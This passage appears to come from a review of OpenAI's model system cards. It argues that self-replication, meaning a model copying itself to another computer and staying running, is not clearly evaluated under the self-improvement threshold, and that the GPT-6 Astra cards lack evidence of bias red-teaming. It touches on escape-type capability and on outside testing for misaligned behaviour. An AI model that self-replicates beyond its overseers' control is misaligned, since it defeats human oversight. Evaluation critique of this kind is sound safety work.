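
Self-replication no longer has an obvious place in OpenAI's categories. The nearest is AI self-improvement, where the High threshold is roughly equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a high-performing mid-career assistant, according to a table in OpenAI's Deep Research card. That threshold measures how much a model can speed up AI research. A model might do that very well without being able to copy itself to another computer and keep running there, so a High rating is poor evidence that OpenAI's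 testing covered self-replication.

Coverage of bias remains the most doubtful. The main headings in the GPT-6 Astra card include jailbreaks, health, hallucinations and alignment, but not bias or fairness. The published outside work on GPT-6.2 Astra by SecureBio, Sequitur and AISI concerns biology, hacking and misaligned behaviour. A reviewer scoring the new model on the same criterion would find stronger outside evidence on biological and cyber risks than in o1's card, but would still need evidence that someone had red-teamed it for bias.
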